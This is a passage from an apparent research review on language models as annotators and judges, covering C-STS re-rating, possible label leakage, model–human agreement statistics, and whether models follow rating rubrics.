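The headline gain of "5.4%" is the difference in points between the first and last rows, which differ in their training conditions, training ratings and test conditions. Rewriting the test conditions alone raised the score of the network trained on the original data by 1.1 points. On the same rewritten test, the full procedure gained about 4.3 points (from 69.68 to 73.93). The new ratings alone added 4.5 points, the difference between the last two rows. Rewriting the training conditions without changing the ratings didn't help.

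Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a fifth combination, training on the new data and testing on the original conditions, which would have given the simplest comparison. In an appendix, training on the same averaged ratings with slightly different settings gives a mean of 73.10, so the gain may be nearer 3.5 points than 4.5. They call the improvement statistically significant but don't name the test they used.

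A gain of about four points is still worth having, but its cause is less certain. The test labels and the models' ratings follow much the same counting rule, which applies to about one training item in six. The network may have improved because the models caught misread sentences, or because its training labels now follow the same rule as the test labels. Breaking down the scores by type of condition would help to separate the two explanations, as would a run in which only the counting items had new labels.

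Training on the old labels also did less harm than their reputation suggests. On the unmodified test, the network trained on them scored 68.54, above Claude's 66. It also agreed with the re-ratings far better than the old labels do. This is possible because many of the workers' errors differ in direction, some too high and others too low, and partly cancel out over 11,342 training items. The network also has the advantage of being able to output any value, while a rater has to choose one of five numbers and so leaves many items tied.

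Zhang and colleagues also trained the network on the human re-ratings in the other 70% of the validation set, fewer than 2,000 items, and it scored 61.28 on the same unmodified test. In this case, training on about six times as many noisy labels worked better than training on a small set of careful ones, which is a good reason to want a cheap way to re-rate the whole training set.

### Did GPT-4o see the answers?

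GPT-4o could properly follow the requirement that conditions "accurately match human-annotated labels" only if it saw the label. Suppose one sentence describes a man surfing, the other describes a woman surfing, and the condition is "the surfer". Changing the condition to "gender of surfer" would make a label of 1 correct, and changing it to "activity of surfer" would make a label of 5 correct. Either way, GPT-4o would be choosing the condition to fit the label. This is a problem for the rewritten test because the new condition would be easier for a model to apply than the old one.

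The prompt's wording makes a leak likely, but the published version omits the part that would contain the sentences, the condition and any label, so the leak isn't established. If GPT-4o saw the test labels, the rewritten test conditions could carry information about them. If it saw the old human ratings, the training conditions could carry information about those ratings too. GPT-4o and Claude would then have rated questions already adjusted to fit the workers' answers, and the three ratings in each average would be less independent than they look.

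When Zhang and colleagues trained on the smaller, human re-rated set, rewriting the conditions in both training and test raised the score from 61.28 to 66.89, with no change to any rating. Rewritten conditions that leak the labels could explain the increase, but nearly half of it (2.6 points) came from removing stopwords, and dropping "the" from a condition can't reveal its label. Tidy, uniform wording may simply help a network that has few examples to learn from.

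With the large training set, there was hardly any benefit. A network trained on the rewritten conditions scored 69.39, against 69.68 for one trained on the original conditions. If the rewritten conditions contained strong hints, the first network should have learned to use them and scored higher. This isn't decisive either, because the hints in the training set would have pointed to the old labels and those in the test set to the new ones.

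A leak probably explains little of the four-point gain, since both sides of that comparison face the same test. It is more likely to have affected the absolute scores. The score of 73.93 may overstate what a C-STS model can reach, because GPT-4o may have fitted the test questions to the answer key. Rewriting the test conditions again with the labels withheld would settle whether it did.

### Later use of the data

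In *PoLi-RL*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the re-rated dataset to check a new training method. They started with Qwen3-8B, an open language model that reads both sentences and the condition and writes a rating. They trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces several answers and receives a numerical reward for each.

The training has two stages. In the first, most of the reward comes from how close the rating is to the label:

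reward = 1 − |predicted rating − label| / 4.

The model earns a smaller reward for correctly judging whether the sentences are similar, with a rating of 3 or above counting as similar. In the second stage, it also earns rewards for ordering items correctly. One of these compares the two conditions written for the same pair of sentences, and another compares an item's rank in a group of 24 with its correct rank.

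| Qwen3-8B | Original C-STS benchmark | Re-rated dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 37.9 | 64.42 |
| Ordinary training on labelled items | 40.42 | 72.09 |
| PoLi-RL | 48.18 | 76.08 |

The first row is the most informative about the labels because Qwen3-8B had no C-STS training there, and its correlation is still 26.5 points higher on the re-rated dataset. The two tests also use different items, but GPT-4o shows a similar increase. It scored 44.23 on the original benchmark in Song and colleagues' tests and 62 against the human re-ratings in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which used a different prompt. Much of the apparent weakness of models on C-STS seems to have come from errors in the original labels.

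The 76.08 is the highest score in the table, but it is little evidence of the value of re-rating the *training* items, because Song and colleagues don't compare it with a model trained on the old labels and scored on the same test. Their results do suggest that PoLi-RL still beats ordinary training when the labels are cleaner, though its advantage shrinks from 7.8 points to 4.0. The leftover errors from averaging could also affect this kind of training. If a counting item is labeled 2 where the rule calls for a 1, the formula above gives the correct answer a reward of 0.75 and the wrong answer the full 1.

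There is also some doubt about who produced the test labels. Zhang and colleagues scored their own networks against Tu and colleagues' human re-ratings. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) released a dataset with training and validation splits, and Song and colleagues tested on 30% of the validation split. In the CASE paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the ratings in both splits as re-annotated and use 851 validation items as a test set. If those validation ratings include the ones from GPT-4o and Claude, a model can raise its score by matching other language models' ratings, even when those are wrong. This problem doesn't arise if the ratings are Tu and colleagues'. The published descriptions are consistent with either possibility, so the scores of 76.08 and 73.93 can't safely be compared.

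Not all researchers have moved to the re-rated version. Cheng, Qian and colleagues (2026) still name the 2023 dataset as their C-STS test in *Focusing Condition*. Their best Spearman correlation on it is 37.9, for a method that steers a language model's embeddings toward the condition without training.

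## How closely do model ratings match human ratings?

On C-STS, ratings from GPT-4o and Claude correlated with careful human ratings at 62 and 66, respectively. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how models do on ordinary similarity ratings and other kinds of judgement. Li and colleagues compared twelve graduate students with six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B) on 25 items from each of six benchmarks.

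The benchmarks were STS-B, SummEval, MT-Bench, ToxiGen (toxic statements), MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each student and each model rated all 150 items on three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100) and could use fractions. The models ran without hidden reasoning and returned a single number with no explanation.

### Similarity is the easy case

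The table gives the results on the 0–5 scale. The main column shows the absolute-agreement ICC between the average ratings of the six models and those of the twelve students.

| Benchmark | Models' average against students' (ICC) | Average gap, as % of the scale | Among the students (ICC) | Among the models (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 10.2 | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 9.5 | 0.949 | 0.957 |
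| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 13.0 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 10.0 | 0.930 | 0.573 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 15.7 | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 8.5 | 0.899 | 0.632 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 11.1 | 0.957 | 0.944 |

Models and students agree very well on sentence similarity (STS-B) and much less well on summaries (SummEval) and chatbot answers (MT-Bench). But MT-Bench, which has the lowest ICC, also has the smallest average gap between model and student ratings, and the gap on SummEval is no larger than the one on STS-B.

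ICC depends on how much the items differ. If we ignore any constant shift between raters, it is roughly V / (V + E), where V is the variance between items and E is the variance of the errors. If errors were equally large on both datasets, STS-B's items would need about seven times the variance of SummEval's to produce an ICC of 0.905 on STS-B and 0.582 on SummEval. That is plausible, since sentence pairs can range from unrelated to equivalent, while most summaries from competent systems are decent. Part of the difference in ICC may therefore come from the items rather than from any weakness of models at judging summaries.

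It can't all come from the items, though, because the students rated the same summaries and agreed with one another much better than the models did. The figures of 0.930 and 0.573 appear to be reliabilities for the averages of whole panels, which favors the larger panel. If an average of k raters has reliability R, a single rater has

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R).

This gives about 0.53 for one student and 0.18 for one model on SummEval. On STS-B it gives 0.79 for one student and 0.84 for one model, so a single model was at least as consistent with the other models as a student was with the other students. Some of the low agreement on SummEval comes from differences in how high the ratings are overall, since Li and colleagues found a fairly high correlation between models and students there despite the low ICC.

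### What the pooled figure hides

The pooled ICC of 0.853 is well above 0.72, the average of the six benchmarks' separate ICCs. Pooling adds the differences between benchmarks to the variance. If dilemmas tend to get low ratings and chatbot answers high ones, a rater who only recognized which benchmark an item came from would get part of the order right.

Agreement between people is also lower when the comparison is limited to one task. In *StudioBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems make films, three people rated each film. One rater's scores had a correlation of 0.896 with the mean of the other two across all films, but only 0.692 among films made for the same task. For someone re-rating a single dataset, the most relevant figure is the one for that dataset or the most similar one available.

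Twenty-five items is also a small sample. Fisher's approximation gives rough 95% intervals of 0.80 to 0.96 for STS-B, 0.26 to 0.79 for SummEval and 0.17 to 0.75 for MT-Bench. The difference between STS-B and MT-Bench is therefore probably real, but the order of the bottom three could easily change with another sample.

For the same reason, the finding that a 0–5 scale works best should be treated with some caution. The pooled ICC was 0.853 on that scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10, but the ICC for STS-B was highest on 0–100 (0.928) and for MT-Bench on 0–10 (0.570). The choice of model made more difference than the choice of scale. Over all 150 items on the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o alone had an ICC of 0.816 with the students' average, compared with 0.596 for Mistral 7B.

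### People and models on the same similarity tests

Li and colleagues used new ratings from both people and models and ignored the stored labels. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) instead measured how well people and nine language models each matched the stored labels. They gave both groups the same instructions and had them rate sentence pairs from four similarity datasets, one of them in three languages. The scores below are Spearman correlations multiplied by 100.

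| Dataset | People (95% interval) | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK-R | 82.6 (69–91) | 68.5 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 66.7 |
| STS12 | 91.2 (85–95) | 83.2 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| STS-B | 80.4 (68–88) | 89.3 | 89.7 | 83.8 | 85.4 |
| STS22, English | 78.4 (59–89) | 67.8 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| STS22, Arabic | 67.5 (42–83) | 57.1 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 56.9 |
| STS22, Russian | 58.7 (29–78) | 71.9 | 67.2 | 64.9 | 78.6 |
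| Average | 76.5 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 69.3 | 75.0 |

On average, the better models scored within a couple of points of people, and GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4.1 or the much smaller Mistral model. The differences were larger on some individual datasets, with people scoring 14 points higher than GPT-5 on SICK-R but 9 points lower on STS-B. GPT-5's scores range from 57 to 89, so the C-STS figures of 62 and 66 are toward the lower end of what models achieve on similarity.

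The tests are small, with 30 to 50 pairs each. GPT-5's score falls outside the human interval on only three of the six tests, by less than two points each time. Two people rated the English pairs and one person rated the Arabic and Russian ones. All the raters were male co-authors between 20 and 35 who worked in language technology and had no special training for the tasks.

It is tempting to explain the STS-B result by memory, because the labels have been public for years and models may have met them in training. But the labels of SICK-R are public too, and have been for longer, and the models did badly there. Noisy labels don't explain SICK-R either. One embedding model reached 94.1 on the same pairs, which would be nearly impossible if the labels were mostly noise. (It may have learned from other parts of the dataset, and it can give any value on a continuous scale.)

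The labels in the Russian test look doubtful. El Assadi and colleagues found pairs labeled 4, meaning identical, in which one text included a good deal of background that the other lacked. Their annotator rated such pairs 2 or 3. A model that scores higher than people on this test may just be better at reproducing bad labels, though El Assadi and colleagues don't report how the models rated those pairs.

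### Do models agree with people wherever people agree?

One defense of model ratings is that models disagree with people mainly on items where people disagree with one another. If so, low agreement would be due to the items rather than the models, and model ratings would be mostly reliable on clear items.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), the broadest survey of the time, tested 11 models on 20 datasets with over 70,000 items. GPT-4o matched human ratings best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on categorical ratings and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded ones. For some datasets, the survey also estimated how well a single human rater matched the combined human ratings. On the yes-or-no questions for Persona Chat, a set of casual dialogues, GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.24, even though a single person's was 0.88.

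Even then there were exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.78 on recipe quality, compared with 0.65 for a single person. On news summaries, its correlation was within 0.03 of a single person's. These models are now more than two years old, so the results are best read as a record of early performance.

The defense looks much better with newer models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated the text coding from 14 published political science studies. Each task was to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy, for 100 texts. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, and three human coders used the same written instructions. The coders were the paper's authors, all PhD students. They had no practice round and didn't discuss hard cases, so that they had only the information given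 to the models.

They split the studies at a human Krippendorff's alpha of 0.4.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and people (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Average model's match with a third coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Average model's match with a third coder when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

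The 66% in the bottom row is the share of texts with split coder ratings on which the models sided with the majority. There is always a majority because three coders chose between two possible answers. Random guessing would match it half the time. The models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on these texts as on texts where the coders were unanimous.

Alpha falls when one answer is rare, and in three of the studies with "lower" agreement the coders gave one particular answer for at least 85% of texts, so those tasks aren't necessarily hard or ambiguous. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow. To check this, Nakamura and colleagues ran three further studies with instructions from outside researchers. The stronger models' ratings, at least, still matched the human ratings. In one of these studies, on nostalgia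 in political texts, GPT-5.5's alpha with the original coders was 0.54 and those coders' alpha with one another was 0.56.

They also rewrote the vaguest set of instructions, which was for a task about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with people reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer text. So unclear instructions can cause a good part of what looks like error in both people and models. More precise wording doesn't always help, though. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified rubrics without consulting human ratings, and the models then agreed more with one another but no more with people.

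### Where the pattern breaks

El Assadi and colleagues report a counterexample in the same paper as their similarity results, with a pattern close to the reverse of what the defense predicts. When judging which documents were relevant to a search, pairs of annotators agreed well, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.85, but people averaged 88.3 against the stored answers and the best language model scored 78.0. People agreed much less when classifying short texts by emotion, toxicity or sentiment, yet GPT-5 was level with them at 78.9 to 79.1.

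*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which nine people rated 300 machine-written responses and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. With agreement that high, noise in the human ratings can't be the main reason the two tested models disagreed with people. Both models run on a local machine, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

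In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied a task that people do badly. Twenty-four linguistics students marked sentences from TED talks as evaluative or not, then classified the evaluative ones as expressing a feeling (affect), a view of someone's conduct (judgement) or a view of a thing (appreciation). A senior linguist marked 440 of the sentences, and three open-weight models did the same task.

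| Krippendorff's alpha | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and the senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the senior linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and the senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

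The students agreed most on whether a sentence was evaluative at all, while the models did best on affect. So agreement with the models doesn't track agreement between people, although both groups had difficulty with judgement. The models did well on affect partly because they chose it too often. They identified 84% to 90% of the sentences that the linguist had marked as affect but only 16% to 22% of those marked as judgement, and they labelled many of the other judgement sentences as affect.

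On all three categories, each model still agreed with the linguist more than the students agreed with one another. But this comparison favors the models, because Imamovic and colleagues tried three prompts and kept the one that best matched the linguist, while the students had no such tuning. None of the alphas in the table is high enough to justify using anyone's answers as an answer key.

The study does show a weakness in the defense, because people disagree for more than one reason. Sometimes a text is ambiguous, and a good model should be uncertain too. But one student marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as containing no evaluation, and Imamovic and colleagues attribute such lapses to fatigue, inattention or limited English. A model doesn't get tired, so it can do better than people on those items. Low agreement between people is therefore a poor guide to how a model will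 do unless someone has checked what they disagreed about.

### Newer models

By autumn 2026, researchers were using models far stronger than those in the similarity tests, mostly to check other systems' output. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether a chatbot had given in to pressure from a user. In 118 of 120 cases where the two models agreed, the majority of three human annotators gave the same answer. In 60 cases where the models disagreed, the annotators sided with Claude 29 times and with GPT 27 times, and the kappa among the annotators fell to 0.46. These results strongly support the idea that models and people find the same cases difficult, for a question with a fairly definite answer.

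*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Sol to spot two contrastive sentence patterns in research papers. The model's kappa with a human check was 0.79 for both patterns. *AStockArena* (2026), which examines AI agents' investment decisions, reports kappas of 0.823 for GPT-6 Pro and 0.783 for GPT-6 Astra against an expert consensus on one of four criteria. These figures are far above GPT-4o's 2024 average of 0.28, but the tasks are too different for the increase to measure progress.

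A stronger model can still be more or less strict than people. *EJAI* (2026) compared GPT-4o and the newer GPT-6 Astra with human raters on whether sources supported the claims in AI-written answers. The human raters found 9.5% of the claims unsupported. GPT-4o was more lenient, at 3.8%, and Astra was stricter, at 13.5%. Both human raters had accepted 15 of the 18 claims that only Astra rejected, and 11 of those 15 depended on the same question of scope. Settling that question either way would remove most of the difference.

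Rating levels can differ much more on a graded scale. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two people and three models rated 73 claims from 1 to 5. The table compares the second person and each model with the first person.

| Match with the first annotator | Second annotator | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rating | 58% | 56% | 27% | 19% |
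| Within one point | 96% | 93% | 74% | 56% |
| Spearman | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Alpha | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

GPT-5's ratings were close enough to the human ratings that it could have served as a third annotator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the claims in a moderately similar order but rated them far higher. For the system whose claims scored highest, Claude's mean rating was 4.42 and the annotator's was 2.71. Spearman correlation compares only rank order, so the three models look fairly close by that measure, but new labels from Claude would have been useless on the old scale without correction. The papers on C-STS report only Spearman for GPT-4o and Claude, so they don't show whether those models' ratings were also higher or lower than the human ones.

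### Which people are the standard?

Many of these verdicts depend on whether the model is compared with one person or with a panel's average. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.50 and their errors are independent, averaging cancels much of the error. Any rater, including a model a little worse than a person, will then correlate better with the panel's average than with one of its members.

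| Correlation with | The model | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| The average of eleven people | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The model does worse than people in both comparisons. But it would wrongly appear to do better if its correlation with the panel (0.57) were compared with the correlation between two people (0.50).

A milder version of this mismatch is common. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) found a kappa of 0.591 between GPT-5.5 and the majority vote of human annotators. Pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.724, so the paper puts the model at 82% of the human ceiling. But a majority vote is less noisy than one expert's ratings, so an expert would probably have scored above 0.724 against it, and the 82% is probably too high. Agreement between annotators can be very different from their agreement with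 the reference labels. In the STS-B test in *HUME*, the two annotators had a correlation of only 0.58 with each other but scored 80.4 against the stored labels, and GPT-5's 89.3 should be compared with the 80.4.

The fair method is to leave out each human rater in turn and compare how well that person and the model agree with the remaining raters. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) does this for ratings of how well clinicians talk to patients. After the study dropped one group of raters, GPT-5.4 had an ICC of 0.702 with the rest (95% interval 0.570 to 0.800). This estimate may be slightly high because the researchers chose GPT-5.4 as the best of several models on human ratings from the same study. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) uses a formal version of this method, the Alternative Annotator Test of Calderon and colleagues, to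 decide whether a model can replace a human annotator when scoring students' answers.

In *AStockArena*, two authors labelled the cases separately and then settled on a joint answer by discussion. Each author's agreement with the joint answer is high partly because that author helped decide it, so this agreement can't serve as a baseline for the two GPT-6 models.

Agreement also depends on whether the human raters are experts. In the 2024 survey, every model's graded ratings correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggested that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, but they called this speculation. Nakamura and colleagues later recruited five specialists to code 20 texts from each of two studies. On the texts where the models mostly agreed with one another, two specialists gave the same answer 93% of the time,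 a specialist and a model 90%, and a specialist and a paid crowd worker 68%. On the texts that divided the models, two specialists agreed only 60% of the time and a specialist and a model 56%. If crowd workers had been the standard, the models would have scored much lower on the first group of texts, even though their answers were close to the specialists'.

Human raters sometimes share no common standard. Zamaraeva and colleagues also had two experienced researchers mark which uses of "rather than" annoyed them. Each found about one in ten recent uses annoying, but they seldom picked the same ones. A model could learn to predict which uses annoy one researcher, but its predictions would be wrong for the other.

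No agreement figure has been published for the four annotators who produced the C-STS standard. If each item got one rating, and two annotators would have had a correlation of 70 on the same items, noise in the ratings would limit even an error-free model to about 84 (100 × √0.70). Claude's 66 would then be slightly below what another annotator would have scored. If the correlation between annotators was nearer 60, Claude's score would be higher than another annotator's.

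## Do models apply the rubric they are given?

Claude's correlation of 66 with careful human ratings doesn't show that it used the rubric. A model could rate sentence pairs by a general notion of similarity learned in training, without using the definitions of the five points, and still put the pairs in roughly the order that people do.

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) computed the *perplexity* of machine-written texts, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity involves no criterion or scale, but it correlated more strongly with human ratings of fluency (0.430) than ratings from models given a full fluency rubric did (0.312).

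Better evidence comes from changing the rubric. *PReMISE* (2026) treats a model and its rubric as one measuring instrument, so a new rubric should produce a different measurement. If a model uses the rubric, its ratings should change where the new version calls for a different rating and stay the same elsewhere. Each point on the scale should also mean the same thing whatever number or letter labels it.

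### Instructions and examples in the first C-STS tests

When Deshpande and colleagues introduced C-STS in 2023, they tested GPT-4 with no instructions, short instructions or long ones. The short instructions were to rate how similar the sentences were with respect to the condition, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the long ones added the five-point rubric. They ran each setting with zero, two or four worked examples. The scores are Spearman correlations with the original labels.

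| Instructions | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 18.7 | 27.0 |
| Short | 39.3 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Long, with the rubric | 32.5 | 41.8 | 43.1 |

Without examples, the short instructions raised the score by 18.3 points. Some of that gain came from getting GPT-4 to answer in a usable format. In a parallel run on the validation items, 59% of its outputs were unusable when it had neither instructions nor examples, and Deshpande and colleagues replaced them with random numbers. With four examples, fewer than 1% were unusable and the short instructions still added 16.6 points, so telling GPT-4 what the task was also helped.

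Going from no examples to four added 4.3 points with the short instructions and 10.6 with the long ones. The effect of the rubric itself is the difference between the bottom two rows, and it is negative in every column. The rubric lowered results by 6.8 points without examples and by about half a point with four.

This is still weak evidence that GPT-4 ignored the rubric. Even Tu and colleagues' careful re-ratings reached only 49.2 against the original labels, so there was little room to improve on 43.6. A rubric also serves largely to set the level of the ratings, which Spearman correlation does not measure.

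### Does a definition add anything to a name?

Murugadoss and colleagues ran a broader version of this comparison on eight datasets with 34 criteria. One prompt asked the model only to rate the quality of a response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). Another named the criterion, such as "coherence", without defining it. The last defined the criterion and described what earns each score. The table shows Pearson correlations between the model's ratings and human ratings. Pearson correlation is similar to Spearman but uses the ratings themselves instead of their ranks.

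| Model | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.054 from the name of the criterion and a further 0.001 from the rest of the rubric. The smallest Llama model gained more from the full rubric than from the name alone, and Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric.

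Some effects were larger than these averages. On two collections of machine-written stories, the full rubric raised the average correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. The criteria there are less familiar. "Logicality", for instance, means how well a story fits common sense, which few people would guess from the word. For harmlessness, the correlation rose from 0.749 to 0.928, but that result may be unreliable. Perplexity had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with the same human ratings, which would be very unlikely with more than a handful of items.

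Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, also varied the definitions and gave them to both people and models. They wrote five descriptions of each criterion, ranging from a bare term to a list that described all five scores. GPT-3.5 rated texts almost identically under all five descriptions, but the human annotators' judgements changed. The more detailed the description, the more often the annotators agreed with the researchers about which flaws should count, up to 94.4% of the time.

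That contrast doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 ignored the definitions. Most of the annotators had little experience of evaluating machine-written text, so they had something to learn from a definition of "coherence". The term presumably appeared many times in GPT-3.5's training data. Hu and colleagues suspect that their definitions were close to what the model already associated with each term.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B mark school science answers using the question, a reference answer and grading guidelines. The model matched the human mark 76% of the time (kappa 0.51) when the only options were correct and incorrect, and 57% of the time (kappa 0.34) when there were five options, including "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant". It was generally more lenient than the human markers and often gave partial credit to irrelevant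 answers. Every prompt included the guidelines, so the experiment shows that finer distinctions are harder, but not whether the guidelines made any difference.

### When one criterion affects another

A model that applies the definition of fluency shouldn't give a fluent sentence a lower fluency rating because it contains a factual error. Hu and colleagues tested this by starting with 1,000 good texts and having GPT-4 damage them in 18 ways, each meant to affect only some criteria. They asked 40 annotators to judge, on a sample, which criteria each edit should affect.

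One text summarizes a conversation in which Brian tells Josh that other tablets are better than Apple's and that a Samsung would be cheaper. In the edited version, Brian calls Apple the best brand and tells Josh to avoid Samsung. The edited summary is wrong but readable. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average ratings fell after this kind of edit and three other kinds.

| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | Absence of contradiction |
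|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Misspell words | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Put sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Contradicting the source lowered the fluency rating by 2.80 points, nearly as much as misspelling words did. Spelling mistakes had less effect on unrelated ratings, changing informativeness much less than fluency. The ratings in the bottom two rows hardly changed, although putting sentences in the wrong order should lower coherence and deleting a sentence should lower informativeness.

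GPT-4 was better at detecting damage relevant to the criterion, but it was also more affected by irrelevant damage. Hu and colleagues told the models to judge only the stated criterion, which improved the results slightly and inconsistently. When they removed the criterion, the ratings still fell sharply for bad grammar and contradictions. So these models seem to apply a default standard of text quality regardless of the rubric.

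But the definitions had some effect. GPT-3.5's ratings on different criteria were more alike with only the terms than with detailed definitions. Definitions also mattered more for terms rare in this kind of work, such as "non-hallucination".

A model would make a similar mistake in C-STS if it let the overall similarity of two sentences influence its rating of one condition. For example, two nearly identical sentences about people at a table should get a 1 for "number of people" if one mentions two people and the other three. A model might rate them higher because everything else matches.

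### Prompt detail with ten newer models

Those tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, and the researchers compared these ratings with the average human ratings. Ten people rated each sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement among the people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity.

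Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested each model with three levels of prompt detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), for a total of 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale per task. They converted all ratings to the 1–7 scale before comparing them. The basic prompt was a single instruction with brief labels for the scale. The short prompt added some guidance and three examples. The long prompt described every point on the scale and added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

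The models did well overall. Their average rating differed from the human average by only 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. The typical error on a single sentence was 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. More detail improved the toxicity ratings but made almost no difference to sentiment, where alpha against the human average stayed between 0.963 and 0.964.

| Toxicity ratings | Basic prompt | Short prompt | Long prompt |
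|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha with the human average | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.941 |
| Average error per sentence | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Average size of bias, all scales | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Average size of bias, without the −3 to 3 scale | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

(These alphas compare a model with a panel's average, so they can't be set against the 0.68 among individual raters.)

The −3 to 3 scale caused much of the trouble. Models using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, and 0.76 points too high in the worst combination. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the zero was the cause. A harmless sentence should get −3, but 0 looks like the natural number for "no toxicity", and it converts to 4 on the 1–7 scale. The models can't have made this mistake often, because the average error was only 0.12 points higher than on the 1–7 scale, and a three-point mistake on one sentence in 25 would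 be enough to cause that. Still, the ordinary meaning of zero seems to have influenced some ratings despite the meaning the prompt gave it. The effect shrank when the prompt described every point, so the models did make some use of the descriptions.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute most of the benefit of longer prompts to the −3 to 3 scale. That fits the figures for bias, which barely differ between the short and long prompts once that scale is left out. But it doesn't fully explain the errors on individual sentences, because the long prompt also helped on the other scales. Among the 30 combinations of a model with one of those scales, the number with an average error of half a point or less rose from 3 with the short prompt to 16 with the long one. All the combinations with the −3 to 3 scale had an average error above half a point, even with the long prompt.

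The improvement may come from the examples rather than the rubric, though. The long prompt added definitions, principles, a procedure and examples together, and the examples included the human panel's ratings. A model could have learned how strict the panel was from those ratings without using the definitions. Testing four prompts would separate the two effects: one with neither definitions nor examples, one with only definitions, one with only examples, and one with both.

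Whether ratings were too high or too low depended mostly on the model. Swapping one model for another, with the same prompt and scale, reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of comparisons on both tasks. Changing only the amount of detail reversed it in 38% of comparisons for sentiment and 45% for toxicity. No model was best throughout. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale but ninth in two others. A rubric that fixed the meaning of each point should reduce such differences between models.

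### Stricter instructions, stricter verdicts

The same models also judged answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. They were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response was right. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and neither a longer prompt nor a lower setting for hidden reasoning changed it much.

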